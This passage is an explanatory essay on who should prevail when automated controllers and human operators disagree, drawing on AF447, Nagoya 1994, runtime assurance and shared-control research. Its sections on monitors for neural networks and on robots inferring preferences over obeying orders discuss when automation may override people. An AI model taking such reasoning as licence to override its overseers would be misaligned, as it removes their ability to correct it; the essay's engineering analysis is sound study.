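The computers had correctly detected that the airspeeds were unreliable. They reverted to "alternate law", a mode without the high angle-of-attack protection that normally prevents a stall. The stick controlled pitch much as before, but in roll it now moved the control surfaces directly, just as a gust was tilting the aircraft. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flight at high altitude.

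Investigators simulated what would have happened if the pilot had left the stick alone. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its nose angle and altitude would have changed little. The danger came from the climb rather than from the loss of airspeed readings itself, because the climb used up speed and the reversion had removed the function that would have prevented the stall.

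#### What the displays left out

The pilots saw messages that the autopilot and autothrust were off and that protections were lost, but no message gave the cause, which was that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. The display showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which BEA thinks could have suggested that flying too fast was the main risk. An alert chime sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

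The flight director added to the confusion. It draws bars on each pilot's display to show how to steer, and the bars vanished and reappeared as the computers rejected and accepted speeds. When the bars came back, they were in a different mode, which the pilots never called out. Their target climb rate was 6,000 feet per minute for ten seconds, and it was 1,400 when the stall warning sounded. Investigators can't tell whether the pilot flying followed the bars, but consider it likely that the bars influenced him. A function that recovers automatically can therefore cause mode confusion too. The autopilot was safer in this respect because a pilot had to switch it back on.

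#### A validity check that silenced the warning

Angle-of-attack vanes need airflow to work. The A330's stall warning therefore ignored them if all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, mainly to prevent false warnings. But the measured speeds can fall that low in a deep stall. On Air France 447, the warning stopped while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. On at least two occasions he then wrongly pulled the nose up, and the warning stopped. The design treated "no valid measurement" as "no stall". It could have kept the warning on until valid data showed that the stall had ended, or used an inertial estimate as a cross-check.

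False speed readings had also shortened the warnings at the start. The angle that triggers the warning depends on Mach number, and it rose to about 10 degrees when all three Mach readings dropped. The pilots heard two brief warnings, one of them cut short, and could easily have taken them for false alarms.

#### Why earlier handovers had worked

The autopilot disconnected on all 13 of the earlier flights that BEA studied, and every aircraft stayed within its safe range. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. These outcomes support handing over to the crew less than they seem to, because the records and the crews' accounts show no case in which the pilots carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews did not identify the problem. The handovers worked because the pilots made few changes and the ice soon cleared, whereas the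 safety case assumed that the pilots would diagnose the fault and follow the procedure.

Thirteen successes are also limited evidence, because if they were a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 20% at the 95% confidence level. The investigators attribute the accident to the crew's inputs and failure to recognize the stall, and also to training, displays and the industry's failure to learn from those earlier flights. A gentler handover might have held the nose angle steady for the first seconds, set thrust for level flight and displayed "airspeed unreliable". The aircraft had the data to do this, because pitot icing doesn't affect the gyroscopes.

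### British Airways, July 2026

A handover during an approach leaves much less height for recovery. On 6 July 2026, an air data unit failed on a British Airways A320 approaching London Heathrow from Düsseldorf, and a stall warning sounded. BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, a short notice based on information from the British authorities, says the crew flew in alternate law and declared an urgency. A second stall warning followed at 3,000 feet, "with possible aggressive recovery", and the crew upgraded their call to a mayday.

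IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings* adds that the crew had abandoned the first approach and completed their checklists in a holding pattern. The second warning came on the next approach, and the aircraft descended to about 2,200 feet before the crew stabilized it. It landed without reported injuries.

The AAIB's investigation was still open when last reported at the end of July. The AAIB had not said that the aircraft stalled, and newspaper claims of pilot error were unconfirmed. If the warnings were false, bad data persisted after the reversion and may have prompted an abrupt manoeuvre near the ground. If they were real, the aircraft came close to a stall with reduced protection.

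It is also unclear why one failed unit led to alternate law. On the related A330, the computers can reject one of three airspeeds and continue normally with the other two, reverting only if those two also disagree. The A330's stall warning uses the highest valid angle of attack, so a single vane that reads too high can set it off after a reversion. If the A320 works the same way, one faulty unit could explain the warnings but probably not the reversion.

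### When the sensor is a neural network

Residual tests are harder to build for software that interprets camera images. Engineers can predict an airspeed from ground speed and wind, but they have no comparable equation for what a street should look like. A neural network trained on clear daylight images will still produce an answer for a picture taken in fog, and its confidence score can be high because it was trained only to distinguish between the kinds of things in its training images.

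Researchers therefore add a monitor that measures how far an input lies from the training data. A common method reduces each image to a list of numbers, $z$, taken from inside the network. If the training images have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the distance is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

For a single number, $D$ is $|z-\mu|/\sigma$, the deviation from $\mu$ divided by its usual spread. The monitor gives a warning when $D$ exceeds a threshold. Another method is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

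A network can still give a correct estimate when its input is unfamiliar. A strange billboard beside the road may produce a large distance even though the estimate of the car's position is perfect. It is more dangerous when a monitor misses a wrong estimate because the input looks familiar, for example when old lane markings look ordinary but lead the wrong way. Engineers therefore have to test whether a monitor's warnings coincide with the network's mistakes.

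At 20 images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of images raises 12 false alarms a minute. A persistence check helps less than it would with random noise, because consecutive images are nearly identical.

Some researchers now pair a fast check for unusual scenes with a slower language model that chooses a fallback. The vehicle has to keep a safe manoeuvre available until the model has chosen one.

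### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a complex controller, which may include a neural network, runs the machine most of the time, and a simple controller that doesn't rely on the complex software serves as a backup. A monitor switches to the backup when the machine is about to leave the region in which the backup could still keep it safe. The Simplex architecture is an early version from the 1990s. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch, which are usually far smaller than the complex controller.

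The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to work. Suppose that an automated vehicle's backup simply brakes. If the vehicle travels at speed $v$, brakes at a rate $a$ and needs a time $\tau$ to switch, the monitor must act when the measured distance to an obstacle, $\hat{d}$, falls to

$$\hat{d} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e,$$

where $e$ is the largest amount by which the sensor might overestimate the distance. At 15 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a possible error of 4 metres, this is 3 + 22.5 + 4 = 29.5 metres.

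The monitor also depends on a state estimate. If the obstacle is 20 metres away and the sensor indicates 60, the monitor will not switch, however carefully engineers have verified the brakes. The proof of safety holds only while the estimate's error stays below $e$. Choosing a larger $e$ makes the proof more robust but causes more unnecessary braking, the same trade-off as in a residual test. Giving the monitor its own sensor of a different kind, such as radar if the complex controller uses cameras, is safer because glare can blind both if they share a camera.

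A backup has to work in the situation that triggers the switch to it. Reversion on the A330 resembles runtime assurance, since a simpler set of control rules takes over from a more complex one. But that backup also relied on two startled pilots, and engineers can't verify a pilot's response the way they can verify a braking rule.

A controller can also consider many possible states instead of relying on one estimate. *Controller* (Cade, 2011), a patent application from the defence company BAE Systems, describes a design for situations in which the sensors can't fully determine the system's state. A probabilistic model generates many possible states that fit the measurements, and a set of rules links possible states to actions. A runtime monitor could use the same idea and switch to the backup if even a small share of the possible states were dangerous. This would handle ordinary uncertainty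 better than a fixed margin, but it still depends on the model. If the model doesn't allow for blocked probes, none of the possible states will include them.

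## Who should prevail when the controller and the operator disagree?

A controller and its operator can give opposing commands even when every sensor is working, because they may have different goals. In the early 1990s, two airline crews pushed the control column forward while an autopilot was flying a climb. One aircraft stalled four times before the crew recovered, and the other crashed, killing 264 people. In both cases the pilots controlled one part of the tail and the autopilot another, so neither had full control.

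### Pushing against the autopilot

The aircraft were an Airbus A310 and an A300-600, which had similar autopilots. Like the 737, they pitch up and down using elevators on the rear edge of a movable stabilizer. The A300's stabilizer has about three times the area of its elevators, according to the FAA's study of the second accident, *Airbus 300B4-622R*.

In most modes, a push or pull of about 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the autopilot. In landing and go-around modes at low height, the same push moved the elevators but left the autopilot engaged and in control of the stabilizer. (A go-around is an abandoned landing, in which the aircraft climbs away.) The conflict then developed like this:

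1. The autopilot, in go-around mode, raises the nose to climb.
2. The pilot pushes the column to stop the climb, and the elevators move nose-down.
3. Because the aircraft stays below the planned climb, the autopilot moves the stabilizer nose-up.
4. The pilot has to push harder to keep the nose down, and the autopilot responds with still more nose-up stabilizer.

Let $e$ be the nose-down elevator angle, $s$ the stabilizer's nose-up movement from its balanced position, and $T$ the nose-up effect of added thrust from engines mounted below the wings. If $k_e$ and $k_s$ are the effects of one degree of each surface, the aircraft stays balanced when

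$$k_e e = k_s s + T.$$

Until the elevators reach their limit, the pilot can keep the two sides equal and the aircraft flies almost normally, so the growing $s$ is easy to miss. After that, any further stabilizer movement or thrust raises the nose, however hard the pilot pushes.

#### Moscow, 1991

On 11 February 1991 an Interflug A310 with 109 people on board was approaching Moscow when air traffic control told the crew to go around. They selected go-around mode at about 1,275 feet, and a pilot then pushed the column to reduce the steep nose-up attitude. The stabilizer reached 12 degrees nose-up while the elevators were 14 degrees nose-down.

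At about 1,500 feet, the autopilot changed to a mode in which force on the column could disconnect it, and it disconnected, leaving the stabilizer where it was. The nose rose to about 88 degrees, the speed fell to 30 knots, and the aircraft stalled at 4,300 feet. It dived to 1,400 feet and climbed steeply again, repeating the cycle until the fourth climb reached 11,755 feet. The crew still believed the autopilot was on. They recovered after reducing thrust in a dive and unintentionally operating the electric trim, and nobody was hurt.

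#### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994 the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an A300-600 from Taipei, was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. These events are from the FAA's study and a letter to the FAA from the NTSB (1994):

| Height (feet) | Event |
|---|---|
| about 1,070 | The first officer accidentally triggers the go-around levers on the throttles, and thrust increases |
| about 1,030 | The aircraft levels off; the captain points out the mistake; nine seconds later the crew engage both autopilots, which enter go-around mode |
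| 1,030 to 880 | The first officer pushes the column, and the stabilizer moves to its nose-up limit in 18 seconds |
| about 700 | The crew disconnect the autopilots; the stabilizer stays at its limit |
| about 570 | An automatic stall protection called alpha floor increases thrust |
| about 510 | The captain takes over and soon decides to go around |
| about 1,800 | The aircraft stalls, after the nose has reached 52 degrees and the speed has fallen to 78 knots |

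The captain had correctly identified the go-around mode, but to leave it the crew had to select a mode other than the landing mode. The first officer tried the electric trim switches, which had no effect while the autopilot was on. No warning sounded when the autopilot moved the stabilizer, and the trim wheels that showed its position were outside the pilots' forward view in a dark cockpit.

Alpha floor then made the situation worse, although it had correctly estimated that the angle of attack was too high. Extra thrust is normally a sensible response, but here it raised the nose when the elevators had little movement left to counter this. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the official Japanese report, lists this incompatibility among twelve causal factors, along with the crew's decisions, poor coordination and unclear manuals.

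#### Why force did not disconnect the autopilot

Learmount wrote in *Flight International* that European certifiers had ruled out letting pilots disconnect the autopilot by force on the column in go-around mode. They were thinking of a late go-around from an automatic landing in fog, and did not want pilots to interfere unless they deliberately switched the autopilot off. The concern was reasonable, but the design didn't prevent interference, because a push on the column could still move the elevators and spoil the go-around.

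Airbus's manual explained that the override was meant to protect pilots from abnormal autopilot behavior, and warned that "a risk of out of trim is real". But crews had already ended up out of trim at least three times. In January 1989, for example, an A300 captain approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around levers and pushed against the autopilot. The nose rose above 35 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before the captain recovered with the trim wheel.

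In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that allowed pilots to disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing with about 15 kilograms of force. Airbus classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines postponed installing it until the flight-control computers needed repair. After the crash, the French and US authorities made it mandatory. In March 1996 the European certifiers dropped their rule.

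The NTSB wanted disconnection at any height because it thought the stabilizer could still reach its limit below 400 feet. The Nagoya figures support this. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet per minute, an aircraft takes about 34 seconds to descend from 400 feet to the ground, nearly twice the time the stabilizer needed. The NTSB also asked for an alert whenever the stabilizer moved, for any reason.

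### Designs for resolving a conflict

Designers have several ways to decide how much effect an operator's opposing command will have, and many aircraft combine them:

| Design | Effect of an opposing command | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The computer does not carry out any part of the command beyond the limit | The operator cannot correct a false estimate |
| Soft limit | The controls resist but give way to enough force | A confused operator can push through the limit |
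| Disconnection on override | Enough force switches the automation off | The operator may switch it off without noticing |
| Capped authority | The operator can always counter the controller's action | The action may be too weak when it is needed |
| Delay before acting | The operator's command stands until a set time or the last safe moment | Less margin remains if the controller has to act |
| Guarded off switch | The operator removes the function deliberately | The operator must know which function to remove |

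Airbus uses hard limits on aircraft with fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer interprets the pilot's commands and moves the control surfaces. In the normal mode of an A320, a pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g. Boeing prefers soft limits. On the 777, the control wheel resists a bank steeper than about 35 degrees, but a pilot who keeps turning it can bank further.

A hard limit is most useful in an emergency such as avoiding a mountain. The pilot can pull fully back at once and the computer will keep the aircraft short of the stall, whereas with a soft limit the pilot has to judge how far to pull. The soft limit is better if the computer is wrong, as on Lufthansa 1829, where frozen sensors made the protection push the nose down. A hard limit can disappear after a reversion, so pilots who rely on it need to know when that happens.

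Yielding to force also has problems, because the operator's override can end as soon as the operator stops applying force. In September 1993 the automation of an Air France Boeing 747 began a go-around as the aircraft approached Tahiti. The pilot held the thrust levers back by hand and landed, but one lever slipped free during the landing and advanced to full thrust. The aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon, with four minor injuries.

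Disconnection on override avoids that problem but can happen by accident. In March 1994, a month before Nagoya, an Aeroflot A310 crashed in Siberia after the captain's son, sitting at the controls, turned the wheel against the autopilot. After about half a minute, the autopilot disconnected from the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. A light came on but no warning sounded, and the pilots did not notice in time. All 75 people on board died. The A310 had accidents or near-accidents both when the autopilot stayed engaged against force on the controls and when part of it disconnected.

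An off switch ends the conflict only if it leaves the operator enough control, which the cutout switches on Ethiopian 302 did not. Limiting the controller's authority, as the revised MCAS does, is a better safeguard in this respect because it works before anyone has diagnosed a fault.

### What US rules require

Three US rules for airliners set conditions for these designs, but none gives the controller or the operator general priority. Section 25.672, reproduced in FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (1970), covers automatic systems that an aircraft needs to meet the handling rules. Section 25.1329, in *Flight guidance system* from eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, covers autopilots and autothrottles. Section 25.1302, in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, covers cockpit equipment generally.

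| Rule | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 25.672 | A clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if the pilot did not know about it; a way to counter a failure initially, by switching the system off or moving the controls normally, without exceptional skill or strength; a safely controllable aircraft after any single failure |
| 25.1302 | Predictable and unambiguous behavior; a way for the crew to intervene that suits the task; where practicable, help in managing errors that designers can reasonably expect |
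| 25.1329 | Quick-disconnect controls within each pilot's reach; a display of active and armed modes, transitions and reversions; a light and a sound when the autopilot disengages; no potential hazard when the crew override the autopilot or autothrottle by force |

The override requirement in 25.1329 addresses what happened at Nagoya. Rosenkrans reports that it dates from 2006, when the FAA amended the rule for the first time since 1964. It specifies a result rather than a mechanism, so a manufacturer could comply by disconnecting the autopilot or by stopping it from moving the stabilizer while the pilot pushes on the controls. The equivalent helicopter rule, in eCFR's *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, more directly requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot. For airliners, the industry design guidance in *SE032* recommends that autopilots yield to significant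 force on the controls.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added two requirements to a related rule on flight controls. The crew must get an alert when the controls enter a mode that significantly changes how the aircraft handles, and an indication when the primary controls are near the limit of their authority. The second requirement might have helped the Nagoya captain, who took over without knowing where the stabilizer was.

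Because 25.672 lets the pilot counter a failure either by deactivation or by overriding it, it doesn't require every function to yield to force. Applying the rule also depends on assumptions about pilots. With MCAS, for example, whether countering a failure took "exceptional" skill depended on how quickly an ordinary crew would recognize the fault.

### When automation should prevail

The case for automatic priority is strongest when the operator can't respond, because a warning is then useless. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter up if it is about to hit the ground. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that in 2016 the system saved an F-16 whose pilot was unconscious, its fourth confirmed save.

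The system compares the aircraft's GPS position and projected path with a digital terrain map, and starts a recovery at the last moment, as the AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, explains. For a rough idea of how late that is, suppose an aircraft is diving at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, needs a time $\tau$ to level its wings, and then pulls $n$ g. The height it needs is about

$$h = v\tau\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)g}.$$

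An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive loses about 340 metres of height during a recovery. It loses 125 metres in the one second it takes to level the wings and another 213 metres in a 5 g pull. Without a recovery, it would reach the ground from that height in 2.7 seconds. A conscious pilot who was aware of the ground would normally have pulled up earlier, so waiting until then makes it more likely that the recovery is needed. The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" the pilot above preventing collisions, and the pilot can override a recovery with a switch on the stick.

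AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, though the page is undated. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those, which would be almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The laboratory helped develop the system, and its page does not report the number of unwanted activations, but the confirmed saves are good evidence that late automatic intervention can work.

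Terrain warning systems have achieved a similar result in airliners without taking control from the pilots. The NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, credits them with a 98% reduction in airline accidents of this kind over two decades. Airliners have two pilots and fly far more predictable paths than fighters, so a warning usually gives the pilots enough time to respond.

The collision-avoidance system on airliners tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organization, studied 1,184 such cases over 12 months and found that only 38% of pilots followed the correct procedure, according to Air Freight News' *Pilots mishandle mid-air crash warnings, European report finds*. An incorrect response can bring aircraft closer together, though it doesn't always. In 2002, 71 people died in a collision over Überlingen, Germany,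 after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while its collision-avoidance system was telling it to climb. The other aircraft was descending as its own system had instructed.

Operators may also choose to leave automation in charge. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure and its Garmin Autoland system engaged automatically, the system's first activation in service. The pilots put on oxygen masks and remained conscious but left the system on, and it landed the aircraft near Denver (AIN, 2026). Their decision was sensible because lack of oxygen can impair judgement before a pilot notices it.

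### When the operator should prevail

A controller can't respond to something its sensors and software have missed. An operator may see a clear runway, feel an aircraft sinking or hear an instruction that the software never receives. Operators can also recognize situations that designers did not anticipate. If the controller always prevails, operators can't use this information to correct its mistakes.

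This argument is weaker when operators rely on the same faulty data as the controller, or when they are disoriented. On Air France 447, for example, it would have been right for a working angle-of-attack protection to override the pilots. The operator's disagreement is most useful as evidence when it is based on different data from the controller's, such as a clear view outside.

The Japanese commission gives another reason to be careful about automatic priority. It argues that training cannot fully prepare crews for complicated, rarely used functions, because people's ability to think is limited in an emergency. Pilots who don't know why the automation is opposing their inputs are unlikely to find the one button that stops it. The commission wanted designers to account for this instead of relying on more training.

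### Research on sharing control

Nagoya combined two commands that would each have been safe alone. The crew could have landed, or the autopilot could have flown the go-around. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes the same danger in robots that average a person's command with the software's. The combined command is

$$u = K_h u_h + K_R u_R,$$

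where $u_h$ and $u_R$ are the human's and the robot's commands and $K_h$ and $K_R$ their weights. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, the person steers 20 degrees left and the software 20 degrees right. With equal weights the result is zero, and the robot drives into the obstacle.

An obvious safeguard is to ignore unsafe human commands. This helps if a distracted operator steers towards an obstacle that only the robot has detected. But it fails in Trautman's second example, where a robot is approaching a crowd waiting for an elevator. The operator hears that the elevator is coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and sends the robot straight ahead. The software classes the command as unsafe and instead steers along the wall, where the robot gets caught at the edge of the moving crowd.

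Giving the human full control has the opposite problem. Trautman imagines a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the automated car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. If any movement of the wheel hands over control, the driver could cause a crash.

Trautman's alternative keeps several possible plans for the person, the robot and the surroundings, and chooses the most probable combination:

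$$(h, f, w)^* = \arg\max_{h,f,w}\; p(h, f, w \mid \text{data}),$$

where $h$ is the operator's intended path, $f$ the robot's path and $w$ the movement of everything nearby. In the elevator example, the robot keeps an unlikely path through the crowd as an option, and the operator's command makes that path more probable. With the startled driver, no plausible path crosses into oncoming traffic, so the car stays on course.

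These are thought experiments. Trautman proves that the method is optimal given the probabilities in the model, but acknowledges that nobody knows the full distribution in advance. If the software assigns no probability to the situation the operator has noticed, it can still ignore a correct command.

#### Measuring a disagreement

Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, divides conflicts between people and automation into differences of observation, interpretation and action. Wen uses "AI" for any system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator, so an ordinary autopilot counts. The observation conflict is

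$$\text{VOD} = x_A - x_H,$$

where $x_A$ is the automation's value and $x_H$ the human's. On Turkish Airlines 1951 at 2,000 feet, this would be −8 − 2,000 = −2,008 feet. At Nagoya, the crew and the autopilot could agree about the aircraft's height and still give opposite commands, which makes it an action conflict.

Measuring the difference could help a system detect a conflict early, but it doesn't show which side is wrong. The difference is also zero when both sides have the same false value, as on the Royal Majesty. Wen also suggests that the severity of a conflict grows as $e^d - 1$, where $d$ is the size of the difference. The calculated severity would change enormously if an engineer switched from feet to metres, so the formula needs a common scale before anyone can use it to set priorities.

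Wen argues that AI should not have higher priority than people at present because it can't make value judgements, but concedes that the AI then can't resist sabotage. This is a good reason for people to choose the goals, such as whether to land, but it is less convincing for physical facts, such as whether a wing has stalled, because they don't depend on values. Wen also suggests referring conflicts to another person outside the system. That could work in a chemical plant when there are hours to decide, but the Nagoya crew had well under a minute between engaging the autopilots and losing control.

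#### Should robots be obedient?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies disagreements about what a person wants. It shows that if people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows every order literally. Suppose someone prefers tea but orders coffee by mistake one time in five. An obedient robot brings the right drink 80% of the time, but a robot that has seen many orders could learn the preference and bring tea every time.

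The result depends on the robot having a good model of the person. A robot can take people's actions literally, or assume that they choose actions partly to teach it what they want. In a follow-up, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan prove that the literal interpretation is more robust when the robot may have the wrong model, so a more sophisticated reading of a person's intentions can do worse than a simple one.

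Both results concern preferences rather than physical states, so neither settles who should fly an aircraft. A person's taste for tea stays much the same from one order to the next, so a robot can average out mistakes. An aircraft's altitude changes every second, and a pilot's past commands reveal little about whether a sensor has just failed. The conflict between the crew and MCAS was not about preferences, since nobody on board wanted to dive.

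### How strong must the evidence be?

Let $q$ be the probability that the controller's estimate is right, $C_m$ the cost if the controller prevails when it is wrong, and $C_y$ the cost if it yields when it is right. Giving the controller priority has the lower expected cost if $(1-q)C_m < qC_y$, or

$$q > \frac{C_m}{C_m + C_y}.$$

With invented costs, the required probability varies enormously:

| Action | Cost if mistaken | Cost of wrongly yielding | Probability required |
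|---|---|---|---|
| A brief pull-up with plenty of clear sky above | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A nose-down command that the pilot can easily counter | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| A nose-down command near the ground that the pilot cannot counter | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Weak evidence can justify an action that does little harm when mistaken. But pilots would soon switch off a system whose pull-ups were wrong 999 times out of 1,000, so in practice the system needs stronger evidence than that. Capping the controller's authority makes its mistakes less harmful, so it needs less evidence to act, provided the smaller action is still strong enough to help.

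The operator's opposition should also change $q$. Suppose that pilots oppose 95% of mistaken activations and, because they are sometimes confused, 30% of correct ones. If half of all activations are correct, as in the earlier example of a single angle-of-attack sensor, the probability that an *opposed* activation is correct is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 24\%.$$

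The pilot should then prevail over the nose-down command near the ground. If using two independent sources makes 99% of activations correct, the same calculation gives 97%, and the controller should prevail. These figures assume that the pilot is not reacting to the same false data as the controller.

The conditions for each priority are therefore roughly these:

| Condition | Favours the controller | Favours the operator |
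|---|---|---|
| Time available | The operator is incapacitated or cannot react in time | The operator can check the situation and act |
| Reversibility | A mistaken action is brief and easy to undo | A mistaken action could leave no way to recover |
| Quality of evidence | Independent sources agree, and the operator has no better view | The estimate depends on one source, or the operator can see something the sensors cannot |

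Auto GCAS meets the conditions for automatic priority unusually well because it acts when almost no time is left to avoid hitting the ground, and a mistaken pull-up is usually harmless. The original MCAS, which acted repeatedly on data from one sensor, met almost none of these conditions.

The conditions can also conflict. A protection may have to act within a second on evidence from one sensor, with a mistake likely to be fatal. Neither the controller nor the operator can then safely be given priority, because the sensor may fail and the operator may be too slow. Designers have to change the conditions, for example by adding a different kind of sensor, limiting how far the controller can move the controls, or making the protection act earlier and more gently. The command that prevails also has to govern every control that affects the result. At Nagoya, the pilot's push moved the elevators,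 but the larger horizontal stabilizer was still following the autopilot.
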